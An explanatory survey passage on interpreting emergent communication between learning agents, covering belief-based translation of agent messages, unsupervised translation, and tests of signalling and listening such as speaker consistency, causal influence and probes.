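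Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, object that the test was too easy because the agents had met every value many times in training. They included one value in only three training examples, then tested the agents on its other combinations. Agents with the original design scored 0%. Those with a modified design averaged 42%, and no run with low scores on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement succeeded. Compositionality may be necessary when agents have little experience with a value, even if they can do without it for familiar ones. Success on such a test would be better evidence for word-like parts, but some agents with fairly compositional messages still failed.

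*Information Structure in Mappings* argues for the opposite reading of the original results. It treats success on new combinations as a sign that a language is compositional, and attributes the low scores to the kind of variation found in human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues' second language is hard to fit into this account, unless "compositional" includes codes in which every part depends on every other. Even if the account is right, it doesn't justify labelling symbols individually. The thesis measures homonymy on a scale from 0, where each symbol in a given position has one meaning, to 1, where it could have any. Its trained agents' languages scored between 0.53 and 0.69, compared with 0.12 for an ideally regular language, so a dictionary for them would need several entries for most symbols and a note on when each applies.

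## Translating messages by what they lead a listener to believe

Every dictionary described so far started from a researcher's list of concepts. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) instead takes its English phrases from people playing the same game as the agents. It counts a message and a phrase as translations of each other if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

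In one game, two agents each drive a car to a destination and must avoid colliding. Neither receives the other car's position, so they have to exchange messages. To collect English phrases, the researchers paid people to play the game in pairs, using messages of one to three words, and recorded 382 games.

The agents in this experiment sent messages that were lists of 64 real numbers rather than discrete symbols. The researchers call this code "neuralese". The method is easier to explain with symbols, though, and hardly changes when we apply it to them.

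### Why the commonest phrase can be a bad translation

Direct translation, as Andreas and colleagues call it, matches an agent's message to the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends it. In a talk about the work, they show how this goes wrong with phrases like "not sure", which people use in all sorts of situations.

As an invented example, suppose a car is equally likely to be crossing the intersection or not, and the agent sends symbol 7 only when it is crossing. People in the same two situations say:

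| Phrase | When crossing | When not crossing |
|---|---|---|
| "not sure" | 40% | 40% |
| "crossing" | 10% | 0% |
| other phrases | 50% | 60% |

"Crossing" is a better translation of symbol 7 than "not sure", even though people rarely say it. A listener who hears "crossing" knows where the car is, and symbol 7 is just as informative. Direct translation gives "not sure" because people say it four times as often, but a listener learns nothing about the car from it.

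To make this precise, let x_a be the speaker's situation, x_b what the listener observes, and z the message. The listener's belief is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b).

This is Bayes' rule. Each possible situation is weighted by its probability times the chance that the speaker would send z in it, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1. For "not sure", the probability that the car is crossing is 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as before the message. The result resembles the list of probabilities that Godfrey-Smith suggested as the content of a signal, except that it also depends on what the listener already knows.

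The next step is to measure how far the belief β from the agent's message is from the belief β′ from a phrase. Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) log[β(x_a) / β′(x_a)],

which is 0 if the beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score for a translation is the expected divergence:

q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b)) | z, z′].

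The expectation matters because two phrases can agree in one context and not in another. If the listener has to choose between a dark green and a light red, "green" and "dark" pick out the same colour. If both colours are dark, only "green" helps. The researchers estimate the score by sampling:

1. Draw many situations from the game, each with some alternatives that the speaker could have been in, given what the listener observes.
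2. Estimate how likely the agent is to send the message in each of them, and how likely a person is to use the phrase.
3. Turn these estimates into two beliefs and calculate the divergence between them.
4. Average the divergences, giving more weight to situations in which both the message and the phrase are likely.
5. Do the same for every phrase in the inventory and choose the one with the lowest average.

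The last step always produces a phrase, even if no phrase is a close match, so a reader needs the score as well as the phrase to judge a translation. Like counting, the method can't separate features that always occur together.

The belief in the formula is also what an ideal listener would conclude from the sender's habits, which the actual receiver may not believe. The calculation assumes that both agents follow the same policy. Such a translation is evidence that a message correlates with the sender's situation, but it doesn't show that the receiver uses that correlation. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate successfully share an interpretation.

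### From vectors to symbols

An agent hardly ever sends the same 64 numbers twice, so the researchers couldn't count how often it sends a given message. Instead, they trained another network to predict the agent's messages from its situation and used that network's probabilities. They also added random noise to the messages, which smoothed the probabilities.

Discrete symbols take less work because the sender's last layer already computes a probability for each symbol, which is the p(z | x_a) in the formula. For a message of several symbols, we can multiply the probabilities of the successive symbols and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

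This method produces a dictionary of whole messages. The dictionary works for holistic codes as well as compositional ones because it doesn't rely on assumptions about what the parts of a message mean. For the same reason, it doesn't label symbol 7 when that symbol is only part of a message.

### The hexagon

Translating by belief can conflict with translating by action, which aims to make the listener do the right thing. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player conveys a shape and the other pulls a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. Suppose the possible shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few", for the shape with few sides, and "many", for the other two. Speakers of the second language can win at most two thirds of their games.

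To translate "hexagon" into the second language, we compare the beliefs, with probabilities in the order triangle, hexagon, octagon:

| Message | Belief | Divergence from "hexagon" |
|---|---|---|
| hexagon | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| many | (0, ½, ½) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats |
| few | (1, 0, 0) | infinite |

Only the true shape contributes to each sum, because "hexagon" gives the other two a probability of 0. For "many", the sum is 1 × log(1 / ½) = log 2. For "few", it is 1 × log(1 / 0), which is infinite because the listener has ruled out the true shape. "Many" is therefore the better translation by belief, but it leaves the listener guessing between the levers. Translation by action would choose "few", which makes the listener pull the right lever by wrongly convincing them that the shape is a triangle.

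The first approach treats a message as a statement, and the second treats it as an order. Andreas and colleagues prefer the first because they want people to form true beliefs about what the agents are doing. That seems right for labels in a transcript, where FEW beside a hexagon would mislead. Someone who only wants people and robots to work together smoothly might reasonably prefer the second.

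The divergence isn't symmetrical, which affects the labels the method chooses. If we translate "many" into the first language, every word has an infinite divergence, because "hexagon" rules out the octagon and "octagon" rules out the hexagon. An English word that is too broad for a symbol has a finite divergence, but a word that is too narrow can have an infinite one. If an agent used one symbol for both green and yellow landmarks, the method would choose a vague phrase like "bright colour" over GREEN, provided people had used that phrase for both. In practice, the estimated probabilities are very small rather than 0, so the worst scores are large but finite.

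### How much reward a bad translation can cost

Andreas and colleagues prove that if translating by belief leaves an expected divergence of at most D, the listener's average reward is at most √(2D) lower than that of a listener who knows the speaker's language.

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that two beliefs with a divergence of D differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other therefore changes an action's expected reward by at most √(D/2). The listener chooses the action that looks best under the translated belief, but the action's expected reward is calculated under the original belief. Comparing this listener with one who acts on the original belief requires switching beliefs twice, so the listener loses at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D) in expected reward.

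At a divergence of 0.005 nats, the loss is at most 0.1. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, which is the whole range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of 0.69 nats, which gives a bound of √(2 × 0.69) ≈ 1.18. A listener who always pulls "small" on "many" does get every hexagon wrong.

The guarantee covers only games with one message and one action, in which the listener takes the action that is best on average given what the message implies. The proof also needs two kinds of average to agree, because it averages the divergence over contexts where both the message and its translation are likely, but averages the reward over all contexts. The researchers present the result as a source of intuition about idealized games. It doesn't apply directly to the driving game, which takes many steps and has rewards above 1.

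A second result applies when people play in different ways. For example, some drivers might report their position on the map, while others describe where they are relative to something else. If one group's phrases match the agent's messages perfectly, and no other group uses those phrases or matches as well, the method translates every message into that group's phrases. This holds however small the group is, whereas direct translation tends to favour the majority.

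### Colours, birds and cars

The researchers tested the method on the driving game and on two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. For the colours, the possible translations were single words. For the birds, they were the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in a set of human descriptions. In each test, a listener gets a translated message and two possible situations, and has to pick the one the speaker was in. Guessing would be right half the time. *Translating Neuralese* reports these scores:

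| | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to simulated person, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person, direct | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to simulated person, by belief | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, direct | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Person to agent, by belief | 73% | 60% | 61% |

Translating by belief was better than direct translation in all six comparisons. In the driving game, direct translation was worse than guessing. But even translating by belief was only 7 points above chance when it turned the agents' driving messages into English, so a transcript labelled this way would be of little use to a reader.

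The simulated person is a simple statistical model that scores how well a phrase fits a situation, ignoring word order. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving. If the same 23% disagreement holds for translated driving messages, real people could in principle score anywhere from 34% to 80% where the model scores 57%. Only tests with real readers could narrow that range.

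For colours, the translated messages did slightly better than people's own descriptions, 86% against 83%. Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents had found a more effective strategy than the people had. Another possible reason is that the translator and the simulated listener learned from the same human data, so the translator may have tended to choose words that suit this listener.

The researchers also tested driving behaviour by replaying recorded human games with an agent as the other driver. They translated the person's messages for the agent, but the recording couldn't respond to the agent's messages. The average reward was 1.54 with translation by belief, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own code. Agents completed 67% of games with either belief-based or direct translation and 64% with random translations.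 Since they often finished without an accurate translation, the completion rate is weak evidence of whether a translation preserved meaning.

In the printed translations, the five best words for one colour message are "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". For another they are "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". Printing only OLIVE would hide how loosely the word fits. The phrases for the birds include "large bird", "black wings" and "small brown", which suggests that the agents distinguish birds by coarse features such as size and colour.

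### Translating without matched examples

In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) had a sender describe 50,000 photographs in discrete messages. The photographs already had English captions, so they trained a translation model on the pairs of messages and captions. They used the model's success as a score for the language as a whole. The score was a good predictor of how much the language would help a model that later learned Hebrew (a correlation of 0.83), while topographic similarity had almost no correlation with that benefit (0.003).

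In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) worked without such pairs, which are known as parallel data. They describe their work as the first attempt to translate emergent communication this way, and count the 2017 experiment by Andreas and colleagues as having used parallel data. Andreas and colleagues say they had none. They could compare messages through shared situations because people and agents played the same games, but they had no list of messages with correct translations.

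Levy and colleagues trained agents on four versions of a referential game with photographs of everyday scenes. A message has six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and each symbol reaches the receiver as six binary digits rather than a one-hot vector. The versions differ in their nine distractors. If the target is a giraffe, these can be:

- **Random:** any photographs.
- **Inter-category:** photographs from nine other categories, which may still share some content with the target.
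- **Supercategory:** photographs of animals, such as cows.
- **Category:** other photographs of giraffes.

The translator starts as a language model trained on a large amount of English. The researchers then train it on the agents' messages and on English captions from the same photograph collection, without indicating which caption goes with which message. In denoising, it learns to restore scrambled sentences. In back-translation, it translates a caption into symbols and back into English, and learns to recover the original caption. It does the same with messages, translating them into English and back into symbols.

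The main measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with whichever of the photograph's five human captions fits best. The CLIP score uses a separate network to estimate how well a sentence fits the photograph.

| Game | Games won | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
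| Category | 71% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations scored a bit less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one. The differences in CLIP score between the four games are smaller than their standard errors. The differences in BLEU are clearer, although they are based on only three languages per game.

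The most varied messages came from the Supercategory game, where agents used 73% of the symbols, and these were the hardest to translate. In the Category game, which was the hardest to win, agents used only 56% of the symbols, and their messages got the second-best BLEU score. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. They suggest that agents in the Category game relied on low-level features such as angle, background and object size, which take fewer symbols, and that this simpler code was easier to translate. But captions rarely mention the camera angle, so a code for such features should be hard to turn into captions. A simpler explanation might be that with fewer distinct messages, the translator defaults to common captions, which are often roughly right.

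### Whether the English was in the message

The translations read well. In the Category game, a message of only symbol 53 becomes "A man riding a skateboard down a street". If the first symbol is 44 instead, the translation is "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches one of the human captions for that photograph word for word. Changing one symbol replaces nearly the whole sentence, so the words can't each correspond to a part of the message. Both examples come from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores.

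We can estimate how much of this detail the messages could hold from their entropy, which measures how varied they are. In the Inter-category game it averaged 7.71. If the unit is bits, that is equivalent to 2^7.71, or about 210, equally common messages. A translator that gives each message one sentence would then have the equivalent of about 210 sentences for all the photographs in the test, which is enough to distinguish buses from beds but hardly enough to give the colour of every bus. The translation for a photograph of a red and white double-decker is "A blue and white bus driving down a street". Levy and colleagues also report a translation that adds a mouse to a laptop, and describe such additions as hallucinations.

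The messages do carry information about the photographs. In a separate check, the researchers took photographs with only one kind of object and sorted them by message. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to the same one of 12 broad categories, and for 23%, more than nine tenths did. The general subject of a translation therefore probably comes from the message, while many of the details come from what is common in captions.

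Back-translation can't detect every error. Suppose the translator turns "zebra" into the agents' message for elephants, and turns that message back into "zebra". The caption comes back unchanged, although the translation is wrong. To avoid such swaps, the translator has to rely on clues such as how often things appear and what they appear with, and zebras and elephants are similar in both. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) argues that a bad translator's mistakes eventually add up to implausible text, which reveals that the translation is wrong. But detecting errors this way requires long, connected texts, and a caption for a single photograph offers few chances to catch one.

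In one of two controls, Levy and colleagues translated Chinese captions in the same way. The BLEU score was 5.65, lower than for any of the four games. They had only about 30,000 Chinese captions, so the low score doesn't show that the agents' codes are closer to English than Chinese is. But because people can read the Chinese originals, the test does show how misleading a fluent translation can be. A caption about two zebras strolling on grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field."

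The other control was the untrained agents, whose messages scored almost nothing, so the translator does not get good scores from just any input. But the untrained agents used every symbol and their messages were far more varied, with an entropy of 14.34, so the translator may have failed partly because it found no regular patterns to learn. A fluent caption chosen at random would probably have scored higher than 0.07, since so many captions contain phrases like "a man standing on".

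A better control would be to keep the trained translator and shuffle the messages among the photographs. The further the BLEU score fell from 9.21, the more of it would be due to the messages. If it fell only to 8, most of it would be due to stock phrases. Levy and colleagues don't report this test, although it would need no new training.

Researchers in this field have also used shuffling for other purposes. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) compares its results with those for shuffled and random messages. Yao and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each message before training a language model on them, then tested the model on Romanian. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 198 with the original messages, 211 with the shuffled ones and 265 with no such training. About four fifths of the benefit therefore remained when the symbols were shuffled. The experiment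 tested whether the messages are useful training data and did not test whether any translation of them was correct.

In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose a shuffle test for when there is no correct translation to compare against. They translate a text or conversation one segment at a time, then ask a language model whether the English makes more sense in its original order than in a scrambled one. A translator that invents each segment separately cannot make the segments fit together. For 15 language models translating Wikipedia articles from languages with little written material, the average test results correlated at 0.96 with scores based on English reference articles.

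The test needs segments that depend on each other, but the messages in Levy and colleagues' games describe unrelated photographs. Paradise and colleagues say it isn't clear how to apply their test to image captions. It would suit agents that hold longer exchanges, unless those exchanges are too repetitive. Paradise and colleagues give the example of imaginary cows that mostly say "I'm here. Where are you?", for which even a perfect translation would score no better than chance.

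As another check, Levy and colleagues suggest that future work translate a message into English and back into symbols, then give the result to the receiver. If the receiver can no longer pick the right photograph, the translation has lost information the receiver needed. Success would be less informative, because a translator that consistently swapped zebras and elephants would also pass.

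## Testing whether the receiver uses the symbol

Translation by belief relies on the sender's habits, which can be regular even if the receiver ignores them. If someone who lives alone always mutters "milk" before going to the fridge, the muttering is a reliable sign of what they will do next, but it has no effect on anyone else. Similarly, a symbol's label may accurately describe what the sender observes or does even if the symbol communicates nothing to the receiver.

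Lowe and colleagues distinguish two properties. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. They reviewed the measures in use and found that most, including context independence, cover only signalling.

### Speaker consistency

One signalling measure is speaker consistency, which compares an agent's messages with its own next actions. In the version that Lowe and colleagues use, it is the mutual information between message m and action a:

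SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log[p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. Suppose an agent has two equally common symbols and two equally common actions. If the symbol always predicts the action, the score is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it predicts the action 81% of the time, the score is about 0.21, and if the two are unrelated, it is 0. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the measure, rescales it to range from 0 to 1, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

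An informative symbol can still get a low score. In OpenAI's experiment, the colour symbols indicate where another agent should go, so they could be perfectly reliable and still reveal nothing about the sender's own next move.

### Swapping the message

To test for listening, a researcher has to intervene. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. For one message and one action, it works like this:

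1. Take one situation from the game and hold everything the receiver observes fixed, except the message.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn and record the probabilities of its actions.
3. Calculate how much these probabilities depend on the message, weighting each message by how likely the sender is to send it in this situation.
4. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

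The quantity in the third step is

CIC = Σ_a Σ_m p(m) p(a | m) log[p(a | m) / p(a)],

where a is now the receiver's action and p(a) is its probability averaged over the messages. Suppose the sender is equally likely to send symbol 3 or symbol 7, and the receiver goes to the green landmark 90% of the time on 7 and 10% of the time on 3. The influence is about 0.37 nats. If the receiver goes there 90% of the time on either symbol, the influence is 0, although anyone who only watched would still find that a 7 usually comes before a trip to the green landmark.

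Some measures of listening involve no intervention. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages the agent received, and counts high accuracy as strong listening. But a receiver that ignored the messages and just followed the sender's gaze could also get a high score.

Correlation can also miss cases where the receiver does use the symbol. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always announces its next action truthfully to a partner that always chooses the best reply. If the rewards vary at random, the best reply to "action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. Averaged over games, the partner's actions look unrelated to the messages, although the partner uses every message.

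Causal influence has a weakness too, because it weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it. If the receiver always responds to two symbols with two different actions, but the sender has a 99% chance of sending 7 in a given situation, the influence is only about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 if both symbols are equally likely. A sender that has settled on one symbol for each situation therefore gets a low score, even though its symbols are easy to label. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) avoids this by choosing the substitute messages uniformly at random. Its measure, message effect, is the divergence between the receiver's response to the real message and its average response to the substitutes.

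They applied it to a game in which one agent has a fruit, the other has two tools, and the two must pick the better tool for the fruit. Agents without a memory succeeded 97% of the time with messages. Without messages they still succeeded 85% of the time, because some tools are useful for most fruits. The effect of the fruit holder's messages was 5.0, compared with 0.13 when communication was blocked, which is evidence of listening. A classifier could identify the fruit from these messages 37% of the time, against a baseline of about 6%, which is evidence of signalling.

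The paper also found that a label may apply to only one of the agents. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, lower than for agents that couldn't communicate. The two original partners had developed different codes, so a symbol that meant "apple" when one agent sent it might mean something else when the other did.

### A signal that made no difference

Lowe and colleagues used very simple games to show that signalling can emerge without listening. In a 2×2 game, two agents each choose one of two actions, and each agent has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Before acting, the agents take turns sending each other one symbol, encoded as a one-hot vector. The agents had 4 symbols to choose from in 2×2 games, 6 in 4×4 games and 10 in 8×8 games.

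The agents didn't learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round, but communication seemed to emerge when the researchers drew new random payoffs for each round. One agent's symbols clearly went with its next action. In 2×2 games, context independence was 0.41 (0.14 for random messages) and speaker consistency was about 0.2 (0.001 for random messages). With two equally common symbols and actions, a consistency of 0.2 would mean that the symbol predicted the action about 81% of the time. A researcher could easily have labelled the symbols I'LL PLAY 1 and I'LL PLAY 2.

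The researchers then trained agents in three other ways. In one, each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent. In another, they left the part of the network that produces messages untrained, with its initial random weights. In the third, each agent used separate networks for acting and for sending messages. The speaker consistency scores were:

| Training | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
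|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, no message could influence the other agent, yet the senders were about as consistent as before. So a benefit to the receiver can't explain why their symbols came to match their actions. The agents' rewards in 2×2 games were also nearly the same in all four conditions, between 1.39 and 1.43.

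This shows that consistency can arise without listening, but the agents in the first row might still have listened to each other. To find out, the researchers measured causal influence:

| Game | Reported minimum | Average | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The reported influence of 1.4 nats is probably too high. The reported minimum is the score when the message has no effect, which should be 0 by the formula. The three minimums are instead the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols, so the calculation probably added that logarithm to every score. If so, the real average influence was about 0.02 nats in 2×2 games and close to 0 in the larger ones.

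The 2% margin is quite generous. In 2×2 games it allows an influence of 0.028 nats, enough to move the probability of an action from 38% to 62% when two messages are equally likely. The low average is therefore better evidence than the 89%, and the nearly equal rewards support the same conclusion. The senders' choice of symbol in 2×2 games also varied, with an entropy of 1.116 nats out of a possible 1.386, so a habit of sending the same symbol doesn't explain the low influence.

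### Why the symbols matched the actions

Each agent's network processed the payoffs in two shared layers, followed by one output for actions and another for messages. To act well, the network had to learn features that separate games where it should play action 1 from games where it should play action 2. The message output received the same features.

Suppose these features are close to (3, 0.5) when the agent is about to play action 1 and (−3, 0.5) when it is about to play action 2. We give two symbols arbitrary weights, (0.4, −0.2) for symbol 1 and (−0.3, 0.6) for symbol 2, and take dot products as before. Before action 1, the symbols score 1.1 and −0.6. Before action 2, they score −1.3 and 1.2. With a softmax over these scores, the agent sends symbol 1 about 85% of the time before action 1 and symbol 2 about 92% of the time before action 2, although nobody trained it to send anything.

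This explains why consistency remained when the message output was untrained but almost disappeared when the networks were separate. Lowe and colleagues plotted the features for 100 games and found that the shared layers had separated the games by action, while the last layer of a separate message network had not.

The receivers had little reason to use this accidental signal. Both agents could see both payoff tables, so each could already work out a good deal about what the other would do. When the researchers trained networks to predict an agent's action, leaving out that agent's message did not make the predictions significantly less accurate.

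Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could happen whenever the same layers feed both outputs, which is a frequent design, though they don't claim that it is common. They found it again in a version where agents remembered the last five rounds. But their games were partly competitive, which gives agents less reason to inform each other, and neither agent had private information about the payoffs. In OpenAI's experiment, the agents shared all rewards and only the sender knew the goal.

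### When success is enough

A purely referential game needs no separate test of whether the receiver uses the message. In the photograph game, a receiver that ignored the message would be right half the time, so if a pair wins 99% of its games, the receiver must be using the message. Lowe and colleagues accept success as an adequate measure in such games, and Lazaridou and Baroni note that success "trivially depends" on having a code.

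This is evidence about the protocol as a whole, but a single symbol could still be useless. If the sender used some symbol in 1% of games and the receiver guessed whenever it got that symbol, the pair's success rate would fall by only about half a percentage point.

In games where agents can also move or gather information for themselves, researchers often compare rewards with and without a communication channel. Lowe and colleagues recommend training both versions from scratch. If we instead replace the messages of trained agents with zeros, performance may drop because the networks have never received such inputs, even if the messages were useless. Lazaridou and Baroni add that a channel brings extra network capacity, which might help agents learn even if they don't use the channel to communicate.

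*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) combines such a comparison with a measure of positive signalling. Communication made little difference in most conditions, but it helped consistently when the two agents observed completely different things. This fits the explanation from the matrix games, where the messages were redundant.

### Forcing a symbol

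*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a symbol that affects the receiver. Treasure appears at the bottom of one of four tunnels. An agent called the finder can locate it easily but can't reach it, while a second agent, the collector, can reach it but has to search. The finder sends one of five symbols at every step. In a typical trained pair, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75% of the time when the finder sent symbol 2.

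The researchers then replaced the finder's messages with a continuous stream of symbol 2. The collector took an average of 36 steps to reach a point just short of where it could see treasure in the rightmost tunnel, compared with 101 steps with the finder's own messages. In the pair with the highest reward, the same test with another symbol and tunnel cut the time from 85 steps to 41.

The behavior of both the finder and the collector therefore supports the label RIGHTMOST TUNNEL, although the label gives the wrong location for the treasure about a quarter of the time. A stricter comparison would have used a different symbol sent continuously, because the finder's normal messages vary and often direct the collector elsewhere. The training also encouraged listening directly by rewarding collectors for acting differently on different messages. With this reward and a similar one for signalling,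 94% of runs produced useful communication, compared with 28% without either.

Even a symbol that works may affect the receiver only occasionally. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained senders to influence other agents and found that their influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Receivers changed their plans only when a message was useful to them. The more recent *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) takes timing into account by measuring whether the sender speaks when its state changes, and whether the receiver's actions shift towards the new state one and two steps later.

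### A guide with a map

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) studies agents in realistic 3D models of buildings. A navigator with a camera has to find coloured cylinders. It receives the colour of its current goal but not the location. Its partner, the oracle, has a map showing the navigator and all the goals. The two exchange messages at every step.

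Each message is a pair of probabilities over a two-word vocabulary, such as 0.9 and 0.1, rather than a one-hot vector, and the receiver gets a blend of the two words' embeddings. The researchers sorted the oracle's messages into three symbols by the first probability (below 0.2, 0.2 to 0.8, and above 0.8). They described these as "behind and not visible", "close, in front" and "farther in front". A classifier predicted the symbol from the goal's position about 89% of the time, with chance at one in three. This is good evidence that the labels fit what the sender observes.

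The navigator's own symbols are harder to put into English. It consistently sent one symbol for red, white or black goals and another for the other five colours, but there is no English word for this division.

To check for listening, the researchers counted what the navigator did after each of the oracle's symbols:

| Symbol | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | Declare goal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
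| Behind and not visible | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
| Close, in front | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Farther in front | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

The navigator goes forward most often when the goal is far ahead. This seems to fit the label, but a navigator that can see the cylinder ahead will go forward whatever symbol it receives. Another row fits less well, because the navigator declares the goal found more often after "behind" than after "close, in front".

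When the goal was visible, Patel and colleagues replaced the oracle's messages with random ones, and the navigator did just as well. This suggests that the camera matters more than the messages. If so, the two "in front" symbols are accurate, but the navigator doesn't use them when it can see the goal. They may still help when a wall hides it.

The channel as a whole was clearly useful. In tasks with three goals, agents found 70% of the goals with the oracle's messages, 24% with random messages and 26% with no oracle. Since the messages made no difference when the goal was visible, they must have helped when it wasn't. The experiments did not test individual symbols. One such test would replace the symbol labelled "behind" with the one labelled "farther in front" while the goal is out of view, and check whether the navigator goes straight on instead of turning.

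### Decoding a negotiation

A classifier that tries to recover information from messages is known as a probe. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, used probes on agents that divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own hidden values for the three items, and a message has up to six symbols. Selfish agents earn reward for their own share, while prosocial agents earn the sum of both shares. The probes received the messages and the numbers of items available:

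| Agents | First agent's values | Second agent's values | Accepted division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21% | 25% | 94% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% | 80% |
| Baseline | 20% | 20% | 17% |

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with its accuracy without the messages. For selfish agents, the probe was 94% accurate with or without them. These agents asked for everything on every turn, so the numbers of items were enough to predict the outcome. For prosocial agents, the messages raised accuracy from 57% to 80%.

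Among prosocial agents, the second agent's messages carried a lot of information about its values, while the first agent sent almost the same message every time. This is evidence of signalling, but it doesn't justify a label for any single symbol, because the probe takes the whole exchange as input and could succeed just as well with a holistic code. A probe may also recover information that the receiver never uses, as it could with the accidental signals in the matrix games.

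The rewards suggest that the prosocial agents used the messages. They achieved 99% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 95% without, whereas selfish agents did no better with messages (75%) than without (77%).

One printed game supports this more directly. The first agent proposes to take all five cherries and the only strawberry. Its partner, which values the strawberry slightly more, sends 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4, and the first agent then asks for just the cherries. The message probably caused the change, because the first agent's network has no memory of earlier turns, its items and values are the same as before, and in testing it always takes its most probable action. But the first agent had received no message before its opening proposal, so it might have given up the strawberry after any message. To check, one could give it a message from a game in which the partner places no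 value on strawberries.

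## Testing labels on inputs the agents never saw

Swapping messages tests whether a receiver uses a symbol. To find out what the symbol stands for, a researcher can give the agents inputs that the label doesn't fit. If a sender uses a symbol labelled DOG for pictures with no dog, or no object at all, the label is at best incomplete.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tried this with the photograph game, in which the symbols had matched categories such as mammals and vehicles more often than chance. They rebuilt the "informed" sender, which compares the two photographs, and its receiver, and trained the pair 100 times on each of two versions of the game, from different random starting points. In the first version, both agents got the same two photographs, and 96 runs reached a success rate of at least 80%. In the second, the sender might get a photograph of one beaver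 and the receiver a photograph of another, and only 19 runs reached that rate.

### Comparing how two networks arrange pictures

Each agent turns a photograph into its own list of numbers. We can't compare two agents' lists entry by entry, because the fifth number in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares similarities instead:

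1. Give both networks the same set of pictures.
2. In each network, calculate how similar the lists for every two pictures are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1.
3. For each network, rank all the pairs of pictures by similarity.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

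Here is an invented example with two dogs and a car, where "input" means the numbers that both agents receive from an image-recognition network:

| Pair of pictures | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog, second dog | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| First dog, car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second dog, car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sender and receiver rank the pairs in the same order, so their score is 1, even though that order makes no sense to us. The input has the reverse order, so its score with either agent is −1.

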